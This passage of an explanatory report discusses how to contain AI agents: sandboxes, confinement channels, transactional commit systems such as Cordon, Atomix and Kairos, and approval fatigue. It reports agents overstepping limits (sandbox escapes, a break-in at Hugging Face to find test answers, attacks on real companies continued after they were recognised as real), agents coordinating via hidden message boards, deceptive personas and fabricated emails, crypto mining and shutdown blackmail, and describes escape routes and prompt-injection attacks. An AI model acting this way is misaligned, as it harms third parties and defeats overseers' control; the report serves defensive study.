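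Tokens also offer no protection at services that don't ask for them. South and colleagues see no need for additional authorization when an agent searches the web or runs code. That is reasonable for protecting accounts, but it doesn't keep an agent's exploration inside its workspace. If the scratch process can reach the web, it can fill in a steel merchant's public inquiry form in the firm's name and ask for ten tonnes, even though it has no token and nobody delegated the request. The merchant could ignore every inquiry that lacks proof, but it would lose most of its human customers. The firm therefore has to block the request at the workspace's network connection.

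## Giving an agent room to explore

The purchasing agent's scratch workspace needs a closed network connection, files the agent can safely ruin, a place to run programs, a simulated bank to answer payment requests, and a way to start again after a bad plan.

### One run from start to finish

The firm's software could run an evening of trial planning like this:

1. It takes a snapshot of the folder with the ledger and invoices, leaving out the settings file with the bank password. The agent reads the files from the snapshot, but its changes go into a separate layer. Programmers call this copy-on-write, and it means that twenty parallel trials don't need twenty full copies.
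2. It starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Programs inside can't see the firm's other systems.
3. It blocks the virtual machine's network connections.
4. It starts a stand-in for the bank, a small program that accepts the same requests, checks them against the copied balance and returns invented confirmations. A saved price list replaces the steel merchant's website.
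5. The agent tries paying all forty suppliers at once. This would earn €3,600 in discounts, but the stand-in starts refusing payments because the plan is €56,400 short. The software discards the layer of changes, and the agent starts again from the snapshot. Delaying the largest bill, for €70,000, gives up €1,400 of the discounts but leaves €12,200 in the account.
6. The software copies out the finished plan and deletes everything else.

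*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods to make agents faster. It predicts an agent's slow tool calls and runs them early in isolated copies. It keeps a result only if the agent then requests exactly that action and the real files haven't changed since. In replays of recorded runs, this cut total running time by an average of 11.8 to 32.5 percent, depending on how fast the model produced text. The system excludes effects outside the file system, because discarding a layer of files can't undo them. If the purchasing agent had emailed a supplier, the fifth step could not have recalled the message.

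Developers isolate an agent more or less strictly depending on what it needs to access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three approaches. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a walled-off group of processes, and deletes the container's files after the session. Claude Code, a coding agent, works on the user's own computer under restrictions enforced by the operating system. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access little beyond a folder the user has chosen.

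### Three permission tiers

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds AI models, divides an agent's permissions into three tiers. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Tier | Coding agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Browse code, search, read logs | Read the ledger and invoices |
| Sandbox edits | Change local files, run tests, install packages temporarily | Make trial payments on the copy |
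| Full access | Use the network or credentials, deploy or publish software, delete files, rewrite a project's history | Pay through the bank, email suppliers |

Fu and colleagues want a person to approve actions in the full-access tier, because those actions can affect things outside the sandbox. The tiers rank actions by potential harm, so, like OpenClaw's, they don't exactly match the line between the two modes.

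Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but made it ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Many of those approvals were probably correct, but Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

Anthropic then added a sandbox, announced that October in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Inside it, the agent can change files in its workspace and run commands largely without asking, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent. That is good evidence that a boundary set in advance can replace most interruptions, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

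A sandbox can also restrict less than users expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's file tools and its connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's computer, unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Cowork gives finer control over files, since each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The firm could make the invoices read-only and let the agent change only the copied ledger.

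Models are poor at deciding when they need permission, though leaving the decision to them would be simpler. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent software and model on 69 vaguely worded system administration tasks. When the target of an instruction was unclear, the agents guessed instead of asking. They were barely more careful when a mistake could do more damage, and they overstepped most often in live operations that were hard to undo. An automatic approval system is a partial remedy. Anthropic's catches about 83 percent of overeager actions before they run.

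### Realism and isolation

Exploration is useful only if the agent learns something true about the environment where it will later work. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) measured how useful exploration can be. The study gave several models up to 100 steps to explore three kinds of text-based simulation: households, science experiments and crafting games. It then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which carried out tasks in these environments.

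Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent of the facts the researchers had listed as worth discovering, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from weaker open models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. In the household simulation, notes from only ten steps of exploration made the small model perform worse, even when they came from a model trained to explore. Training on tasks alone made models explore less, with Qwen3-4B's coverage falling from 28.5 to 18.8 percent.

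In these experiments, the explorer saw the environment itself. The purchasing agent sees a copy, so it can't learn anything the copy leaves out. It would never discover from an invented ledger that one merchant regularly bills twice, and a simulated bank would teach it only the refusals a programmer thought to include. The firm can make the workspace more realistic by adding real data, working credentials or internet access, but each of these connects the workspace to the outside world.

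The danger depends on how data, network access and credentials are combined. Anthropic warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. It is therefore much safer to give the agent the real ledger without outgoing network access, or internet access with only invented data. The firm could run two workspaces, one for planning payments with the real figures and another for researching steel prices online without any of the firm's records. Credentials are harder to make safe because their purpose is to give access to real systems. A read-only key to the accounting database would at least keep the agent from altering it.

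AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, gives agents a realistic environment, with their own computers, full internet access and goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents raised $2,000 and recruited 39 people for an experiment, which no closed workspace could have shown. But Claude agents also tried to send about 300 emails while working on poverty reduction and promoting a game. Most contained fabricated claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. The organizers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

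A technical limit can back up such an instruction. In February 2026, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), an agent tried to email 34 volunteers from a park cleanup and found that it had no contact list and that its account couldn't send mail outside the project. (A model wrote this summary, so details may be wrong.)

### Agents without a task

The purchasing agent's trials still serve a purpose the director chose. An organization could go further and let an agent decide what to do with its time. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models a memory store, a way to message a human operator and the prompt "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the notes it wrote at the end of each cycle carried over to the next.

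Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, agents started projects. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 went this way. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code that it had no means of running, and found four bugs by working through it step by step.
- In four runs, agents experimented on themselves, for example by predicting their own next action.
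- In seven runs, including all three of Claude Opus 4.1's, agents wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can only store notes and message an operator have little opportunity to cause trouble.

In *Read and Ignore*, a larger study, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found far less activity. They put ten models, mostly small or older, in workspaces with realistic records from a city budget, a hospital, a college and a waterway monitoring program. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each, the instructions let the agent choose its own work. Agents read the records in 96.9 percent of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. In 80.3 percent, they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time. Some of this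 idleness came from the setup. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one.

Different instructions explain part of the difference between the studies. Szeider's prompt also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose topics proactively, while one of Kozachek and Srivastava's prompts was just "Do what you want." The organizers of AI Village likewise urged their agents not to wait around during the free week in February, and the agents built archives, dashboards and a timeline of the Village's history. The studies also classified behavior differently. An agent that spent its whole run on philosophy would fall under a separate pattern in Szeider's study but could count as idle in Kozachek and Srivastava's.

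Kozachek and Srivastava also compared their runs with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty sandbox. With the same open-ended prompts, agents tested their limits in 0.87 turns per run in the sandbox, but in only 0.34 when they had records to read. Most of this probing in the realistic workspaces involved blocked software packages, and few agents tried to escape. The result still suggests that an organization shouldn't assume an agent left in a bare workspace will do nothing.

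Free-running agents can also behave oddly when they interact with each other. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes Anthropic's finding that two instances of Claude 4, told only to interact, drifted into a "spiritual bliss" state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached this state before the halfway point of their conversations. The startup Emergence AI ran simulated societies for 15 days. Fortune (2026) reports no crime in the society run by Claude, while the one run by Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each model ran only one society, so chance could explain some of that difference.

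### Whether an agent has goals of its own

Nobody told these agents to write philosophy or design ant algorithms. This raises the question of whether such an agent acts for itself in a stronger sense than just not using anyone's authority.

On one view, every agent carries out a specification that people wrote, even when it is left to explore. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) comes close to this position. It calls an agent working on a specific task "only a tool", and holds that open-ended agents remain limited by how people built them and only appear to choose their own goals. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026), for example, starts working by itself once the user has been away for 30 minutes, but it selects tasks using built-in routines for maintenance and self-improvement. Its policy forbids publishing, payments and destructive changes to the system. Szeider similarly attributes the three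 patterns to training on human-written text, not to self-awareness.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that goals can arise without anyone writing them. Its *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, where software visibly keeps a model acting until a task is done, from implicit agency, which emerges from training. A model first learns to imitate text by people who have goals, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, then makes the model better at pursuing goals coherently.

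LawZero's main real-world example comes from researchers at Alibaba, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. This shows that an agent can do something its developers never intended, but not whether mining was a goal in itself or a misguided means to an assigned one. LawZero also cites experiments in which models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail, but accepts that these were contrived and that Claude stopped when its instructions put ethical principles first.

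There is better evidence for lasting tendencies that nobody wrote down. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's agents in AI Village neglected assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the models that produced the most in the nearly empty sandbox were largely the same ones that produced the most among realistic records. But a tendency isn't necessarily a goal. One Llama agent created four empty folders and wrote the same meaningless file three times, which looks more like a habit. An agent with a goal would probably look for another route if the first were blocked.

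If agents only carry out specifications, free time is a vague assignment, and the firm's only reason to grant it is the results. The firm should then decide what results it wants, such as ideas for cheaper freight, and ask for them in the instructions.

If LawZero is right, a harmless assignment doesn't guarantee harmless behavior, so even an agent with nothing to do needs a closed workspace and someone to review its logs. LawZero wants to avoid the problem by building a system trained to judge whether statements are true, which would have no drives of its own. Banning free time for today's agents would not remove any goals they had acquired in training, and the firm would lose a chance to notice those goals before giving the agents access to its bank account.

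## How effects leave a scratch workspace

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of ensuring that a program can't transmit information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can see from wrong results that the program calculates badly, but will usually see no sign of it secretly passing the data to its owner.

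Lampson was concerned with leaked data, but the confinement problem also covers effects, because any effect that outsiders can observe gives them information. A perfectly confined purchasing agent therefore couldn't affect the bank or a supplier at all.

### Why complete isolation is hard

A program would be unable to leak data if it were forbidden to call any other program and kept no memory between runs. Lampson called banning such calls "quite impractical", because even opening a file involves a call to the operating system, and that call can leak data. Suppose the system lets only one program at a time open a certain file. The confined program opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0. An outside accomplice reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, so each side knows when to send or read the next bit. The confined program can therefore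 send a message of any length without writing anything.

Lampson sorted such leaks into three groups:

- **Storage channels** are files, locks and other stored data that the confined program can change and an outsider can read.
- **Legitimate channels** carry output that the program has to produce, such as a bill for its services. A bill limited to whole euros from 1 to 1,024 can still carry ten bits of the customer's data.
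- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can work the machine harder or less hard, and an outsider can time the slowdowns.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine what a program sends through both legitimate channels, such as its bill, and covert channels, such as its effect on system load. The customer could, for instance, calculate the bill in advance. The operating system would then have to hide the program's real workload, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Because this can take a lot of computing resources, a customer might accept some leakage and only limit its rate.

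The firm can usually tolerate a slow leak of this kind, because a program cannot pay a supplier by making a computer run slowly. Another of Lampson's rules is more important for agents. Any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or also confined.

### Five routes out

| Route | How the purchasing agent could use it |
|---|---|
| An open network path | It sends a steel merchant's public inquiry form |
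| A service shared with other systems | It reaches the internet through the server that supplies its software |
| Credentials inside the workspace | It finds the bank password in a settings file |
| Notes or files that later runs read | It writes that a supplier has a new bank account, and the paying process believes it |
| People who act on the output | The director mistakes a trial confirmation for a real one and tells the merchant to start cutting |

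Some sandboxes hide credentials from the agent. Willison describes one, Deno Sandbox, that gives the code inside it only a placeholder for a key. Software outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to an approved address. The agent can't copy the key, but it can still do whatever the key allows at that address, so this method doesn't make a bank login safe to use in trials.

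A file can cause an effect long after the agent has finished. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published research on escapes by coding agents. Miner (2026) explains in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that the agent never left its sandbox in these cases. It wrote a file in its workspace, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file. The firm could have the same problem if the director opens the finished payment plan in a program that runs commands stored in the file.

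### OpenAI: an escape through a shared service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests, called ExploitGym, measure how well models exploit security flaws, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could get software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. By Lampson's rule, this server should have been trustworthy or confined, but it could reach the internet and had undiscovered flaws.

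On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file deliberately left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board. They had access to the server through shared credentials that OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board.

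OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server crash. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took that server offline, withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and restricted what agents could request.

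Testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents found a different way to leave messages in the package service, which illustrates Lampson's warning that it is hard to identify every kind of storage a system offers. They soon exploited another unknown flaw to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to their tests. They used flaws there and credentials that people had exposed online, and they copied four private code repositories.

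Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and investigators connected the two a day later by comparing stolen credentials.

The July escape was a containment failure, but the message board began as an authority failure, since the agents used credentials they had been given, but for a purpose nobody had approved. Fixing flaws in the server couldn't remove the agents' tendency to use it this way. Similarly, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

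Good evidence supports this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An ordinary firm can also set an impossible task by accident. If the director asks for a plan that pays all forty suppliers at once without overdrawing the account, a persistent agent has a reason to look for money or information outside its workspace.

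The firm's agent would be much less likely to act on that reason than the agents in these tests, which ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products cut models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The prompt presented the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

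Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, but it carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company.
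- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The second incident shows how far an effect can reach once it leaves the workspace. Claude published a package, and a scanner at a security company Claude had never heard of automatically installed it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. By the time of its announcement, it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The records could therefore have revealed the problem months earlier, but nobody had searched them for it.

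These were containment failures, but the agents did not break out of anything, because the boundary the testers intended was missing. The Opus 4.7 runs also became authority failures when the model kept attacking a company it knew was real, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular could authorize an attack on a third party's systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why one of them kept attacking a company it had recognized as real.

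### AISI: access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

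That means nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such an action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The nine can't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Even if AISI had deleted every workspace after its run, the messages would have remained on someone else's website. An agent therefore isn't memoryless in Lampson's sense if a later run can read anything it has written, wherever that is stored.

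In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several attempts narrowly failed because people were alert, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

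On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The test itself had no monitoring, so earlier actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

Agents exceeded their authority, but none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden them to deceive people online, but permission to download tools doesn't include permission to deceive, just as Koricic's authority to sign admission papers didn't cover signing an optional agreement.

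### What changed afterwards

AISI is extending the detailed network controls it already used in its other tests to its cybersecurity tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. New monitoring will be able to block actions while a test is running. AISI is also checking that agents can solve each task as intended, since faulty prompts in some runs had led agents to believe they had to go beyond the task's limits.

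Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, in August, introduced a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model.
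- Testers verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

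That is fast compared with the Hugging Face break-in, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. But the automatic stop is probably more valuable than a faster off switch, because the main problem in June was that staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Neither change would help the purchasing agent's firm much, because a bank can accept a payment in less than a second.

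### Whether a sandbox is enough

In September 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, where he mostly tries to assess other people's arguments.

One side holds that the sandboxes were simply poor. Green points out that after the July crash, OpenAI rebuilt its package server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked other systems in most networks. He thinks the incident surprised only people who assumed that OpenAI had better sandboxes. Anthropic's August review gives this side some support. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software, although models did exploit several misconfigurations.

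Models have escaped from well-maintained sandboxes. For *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to get out of an ordinary virtual machine. It succeeded three times, even after Dinaburg had installed every update. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents testing the company's new defenses escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. These agents were told to look for weaknesses, so the results show what models can do rather than what they tend to do. Sandbox designers still have to plan for what models can do, because a sandbox is supposed to contain an agent whatever it tries.

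In a passage that Willison quotes, Green also notes that OpenAI's agents changed one another's behavior without escaping their separate sandboxes, by leaving instructions in a shared package store. Green argues that if personal agents exchanged such instructions through email and shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one system to the next. A sandbox can't prevent this for an agent whose job is to read and send email.

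A sandbox is therefore not enough for delegated mode, where the agent has to reach the bank and the suppliers. It can be enough for scratch mode if the firm assumes that the sandbox will sometimes fail. The virtual machine should run on a computer that holds no credentials and has no connection to the internet or to servers that other systems use, so that an agent that escaped would find little it could use. There would still be one legitimate channel out of the workspace, because the firm wants to receive the finished plan.

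## Turning scratch work into official acts

A finished payment plan is only a file, and nobody outside the firm has seen it. Turning it into payments takes a commit. Systems that manage commits for agents mostly follow the same procedure:

1. The agent works on a copy of the firm's files.
2. Software outside the model puts the agent's outgoing messages and payments in a queue instead of sending them.
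3. A checker examines the changed files and the queue together.
4. The software either applies the changes and sends what is in the queue, or discards both.

The procedure comes from databases, which group related changes into a transaction. To move €500 between two accounts, a bank subtracts it from one and adds it to the other, and doing only half would create or destroy money. Atomicity means that either every change in a transaction takes effect or none does. Rollback restores the earlier state if something goes wrong. A database can guarantee both because it controls all the data involved. The firm can't guarantee them for emails to its suppliers, because it doesn't control their inboxes.

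### What an agent can take back

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to give agents an undo function. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code a model generates, so their software acts first and people review the result. When an action can't be undone, they propose limiting the possible damage in advance. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account.

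Acting first is fine for drafts but risky for payments. How much the firm can take back depends on the kind of effect:

| Kind of effect | Purchasing agent's example | If the firm drops the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A draft order in the workspace | The software deletes the draft |
| Compensable | A refundable order for steel | The agent cancels, perhaps for a fee, but the merchant has seen the order |
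| Irreversible | An email to the merchant | The agent can only send a correction |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classification. Its system holds emails and bank transfers until the commit, but makes refundable purchases immediately and cancels them if the task fails. This suits the paper's example of a holiday booking, where the agent gets real confirmations from the airline and the hotel as it goes. But if the purchasing agent worked this way, the steel merchant would receive an order in the firm's name while the director was still comparing plans. To keep exploration separate from official acts, the firm has to hold compensable effects, such as refundable purchases, as well.

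### Cordon: one transaction per task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the fix and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. A check limited to one tool call at a time can't connect the message with the logs.

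Cordon intercepts each tool call after the agent has specified it and before it has any effect. It then works in three phases:

1. In the prepare phase, Cordon records every result and tracks which later results, files and messages derive from it. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Outside actions go into an outbox, along with their destination, origin and approval status.
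2. In the validate phase, it checks the whole task against nine rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may reach an unauthorized destination, even as a summary. Untrusted input can't justify a change to sensitive settings without further validation. A person's approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.
3. In the last phase, it commits or aborts. To commit, it first writes a list of the planned changes to a recovery log, then applies the file changes together and releases the approved messages. To abort, it discards both.

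If the system crashes halfway through, Cordon can use the log to finish or undo the file changes, but it won't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The same rule would keep the firm from paying an invoice twice.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows to test Cordon. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Stand-ins for nine kinds of existing defense stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is weak evidence about other workflows, because the same team designed the tests and the system. The existing defenses' failures are more informative. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a file that controls remote logins, and nobody could have seen that change from the command itself.

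Rollback took about 4 milliseconds and left no unwanted changes. Restoring the files with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences. Cordon makes no guarantees about plugins whose effects it can't observe.

### Atomix and Kairos

Atomix mainly addresses when a commit is safe. When the agent finishes, the software seals the transaction so nothing can be added. It then waits for earlier tasks that use the same resources, and aborts the transaction if one of them has changed something the agent relied on. If two purchasing agents planned to pay the same invoice, this could stop the second one. It wouldn't detect an accountant paying the invoice by hand on the bank's website, because Atomix tracks only calls that pass through it. The firm should therefore check the real ledger and balance again just before paying.

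In one test where every tool call had a 30 percent chance of going wrong, Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks cleanly, compared with 53 percent for restoring a saved checkpoint and trying again. But of 500 emails that should never have gone out, Atomix sent none and the checkpoint method sent 200. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, Atomix sent 300, so its protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

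Atomix also can't guarantee that several outside actions will either all succeed or all fail. If the bank accepts five of the firm's eight payments and rejects the sixth, the first five have already been sent. The software can stop and report which ones went through. Only the bank could guarantee that all eight succeed or fail together, by accepting them as a single batch.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) intercepts an agent's effects, such as network requests and changes to shared files, at the edge of its virtual machine. An agent can get around checks on its declared tools by writing a script, but the script's effects still have to cross that edge. The system can release or refuse each effect, or defer the decision while the agent continues. A fixed policy settles most cases, and a separate model or a person decides the rest before the effects become irreversible.

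Deferring can reveal what an effect is for. In the paper's example, an agent follows an attacker's setup guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Some legitimate projects need such scripts, so Kairos holds the file and lets the agent continue. The script then tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the reviewing model discards the script because there is now evidence of what it does.

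| | Cordon | Atomix | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it intercepts effects | Between the agent and its tools | In an adapter for each tool | At the edge of the virtual machine |
| What it checks | The whole task, against nine rules | Whether earlier work has finished and the data is current | Where the important values came from, and whether unclear cases fit the task |
| Harm prevented | 45 of 45 risky workflows | 500 of 500 invalid emails | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 47.0% to 2.7% |
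| Overhead | 22.7% more time when a person approves every request | Microseconds per call | 17.7% more tokens without attacks, and about 2 milliseconds per file operation |

The results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. With Kairos, agents completed 85.1 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about the same as without it. A version that immediately refused every unclear effect was about as secure but completed only 42.7 percent, which is good evidence for deferring. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so it tests Kairos's decisions but not its virtual machine. On a related benchmark, when a model kept rewriting attacks to defeat Kairos, they succeeded 8.8 percent of the time.

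### Steps that need a real reply

An agent can continue after a file change because it can read the changed copy. It can also continue after a held message if it needs only a confirmation, which the software can fake. But it can't get far if it needs the actual answer. No simulation can supply a steel merchant's quote, for example, because the price doesn't exist until the merchant sets it. Kairos calls such requests "blocking", and someone has to approve them before they go out.

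Guessing a result before it arrives helps only with preparation. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs coding agents' tool calls early, much as AOSPEC does, and predicts the results so that work on later steps can begin. The system never treats a prediction as evidence, and it runs irreversible calls in their normal order. The purchasing agent could likewise prepare one plan for steel at €600 a tonne and another for €700, then drop the wrong one when the quote arrives.

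The firm therefore has to split such a task. It sends the question as an official act, under the separate grant for requesting quotes, then brings the answer back into the scratch workspace for more planning.

Holding too many effects also makes agents less useful. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90 percent of their usual success after one held effect, but only 62 percent after two or more. Rollback doesn't erase the model's context, which may still contain a fake confirmation of a payment that never went out. Kairos therefore has to notify the agent whenever it refuses a held effect.

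### Accepting untrusted material

A sensible plan can still contain an account number from a forged invoice. In information-flow security, software labels data by how much it can be trusted, and anything computed even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Endorsement means deliberately accepting untrusted material as trustworthy for some use. A clerk can endorse an account number by calling the supplier on a phone number already in the firm's records and confirming the account number. Copying the account number into a table or having a model summarize the invoice does not count as endorsement.

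In Kairos, the reviewer gives endorsement by releasing a deferred effect. The policy requires a trusted source only for values that steer the effect, such as an email's recipient, so an email can still quote untrusted text. Releasing one payment does not make its account number trusted, so the next payment to that account needs another decision. Repeating the review is tedious, but it prevents one mistaken approval from making a forged account permanently trusted.

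Endorsement fails if it is too broad. The rewritten attacks that still beat Kairos targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The reviewing model treated all the document's instructions, including the attacker's, as the user's own. A director who tells the agent to "do whatever the invoice says" gives the same overly broad endorsement.

Memories and notes from scratch mode need endorsement too. Suppose the agent reads a forged invoice during a trial and writes in its notes, "The steel merchant has changed banks." A week later, the paying process reads the note. By then the invoice is gone, and the claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. Kairos prevents this by giving any file the agent writes the combined labels of everything the agent has read so far. Once the agent has read one untrusted invoice, all of its later notes are untrusted, including harmless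 ones about freight costs.

If the paying process needs anything from the scratch notes, it should receive only specific statements that someone has checked. Labels alone can't ensure this. Kairos, for example, identifies a value by matching its text, so it can lose track of data that the agent has rewritten.

### Who approves

There is good evidence that approval often becomes a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from an earlier 93 percent. It also describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be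 careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative.

Heavier workloads make this worse. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where AI came to write about 90 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes). Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21. Reviewers mostly absorbed the extra work by approving without comment.

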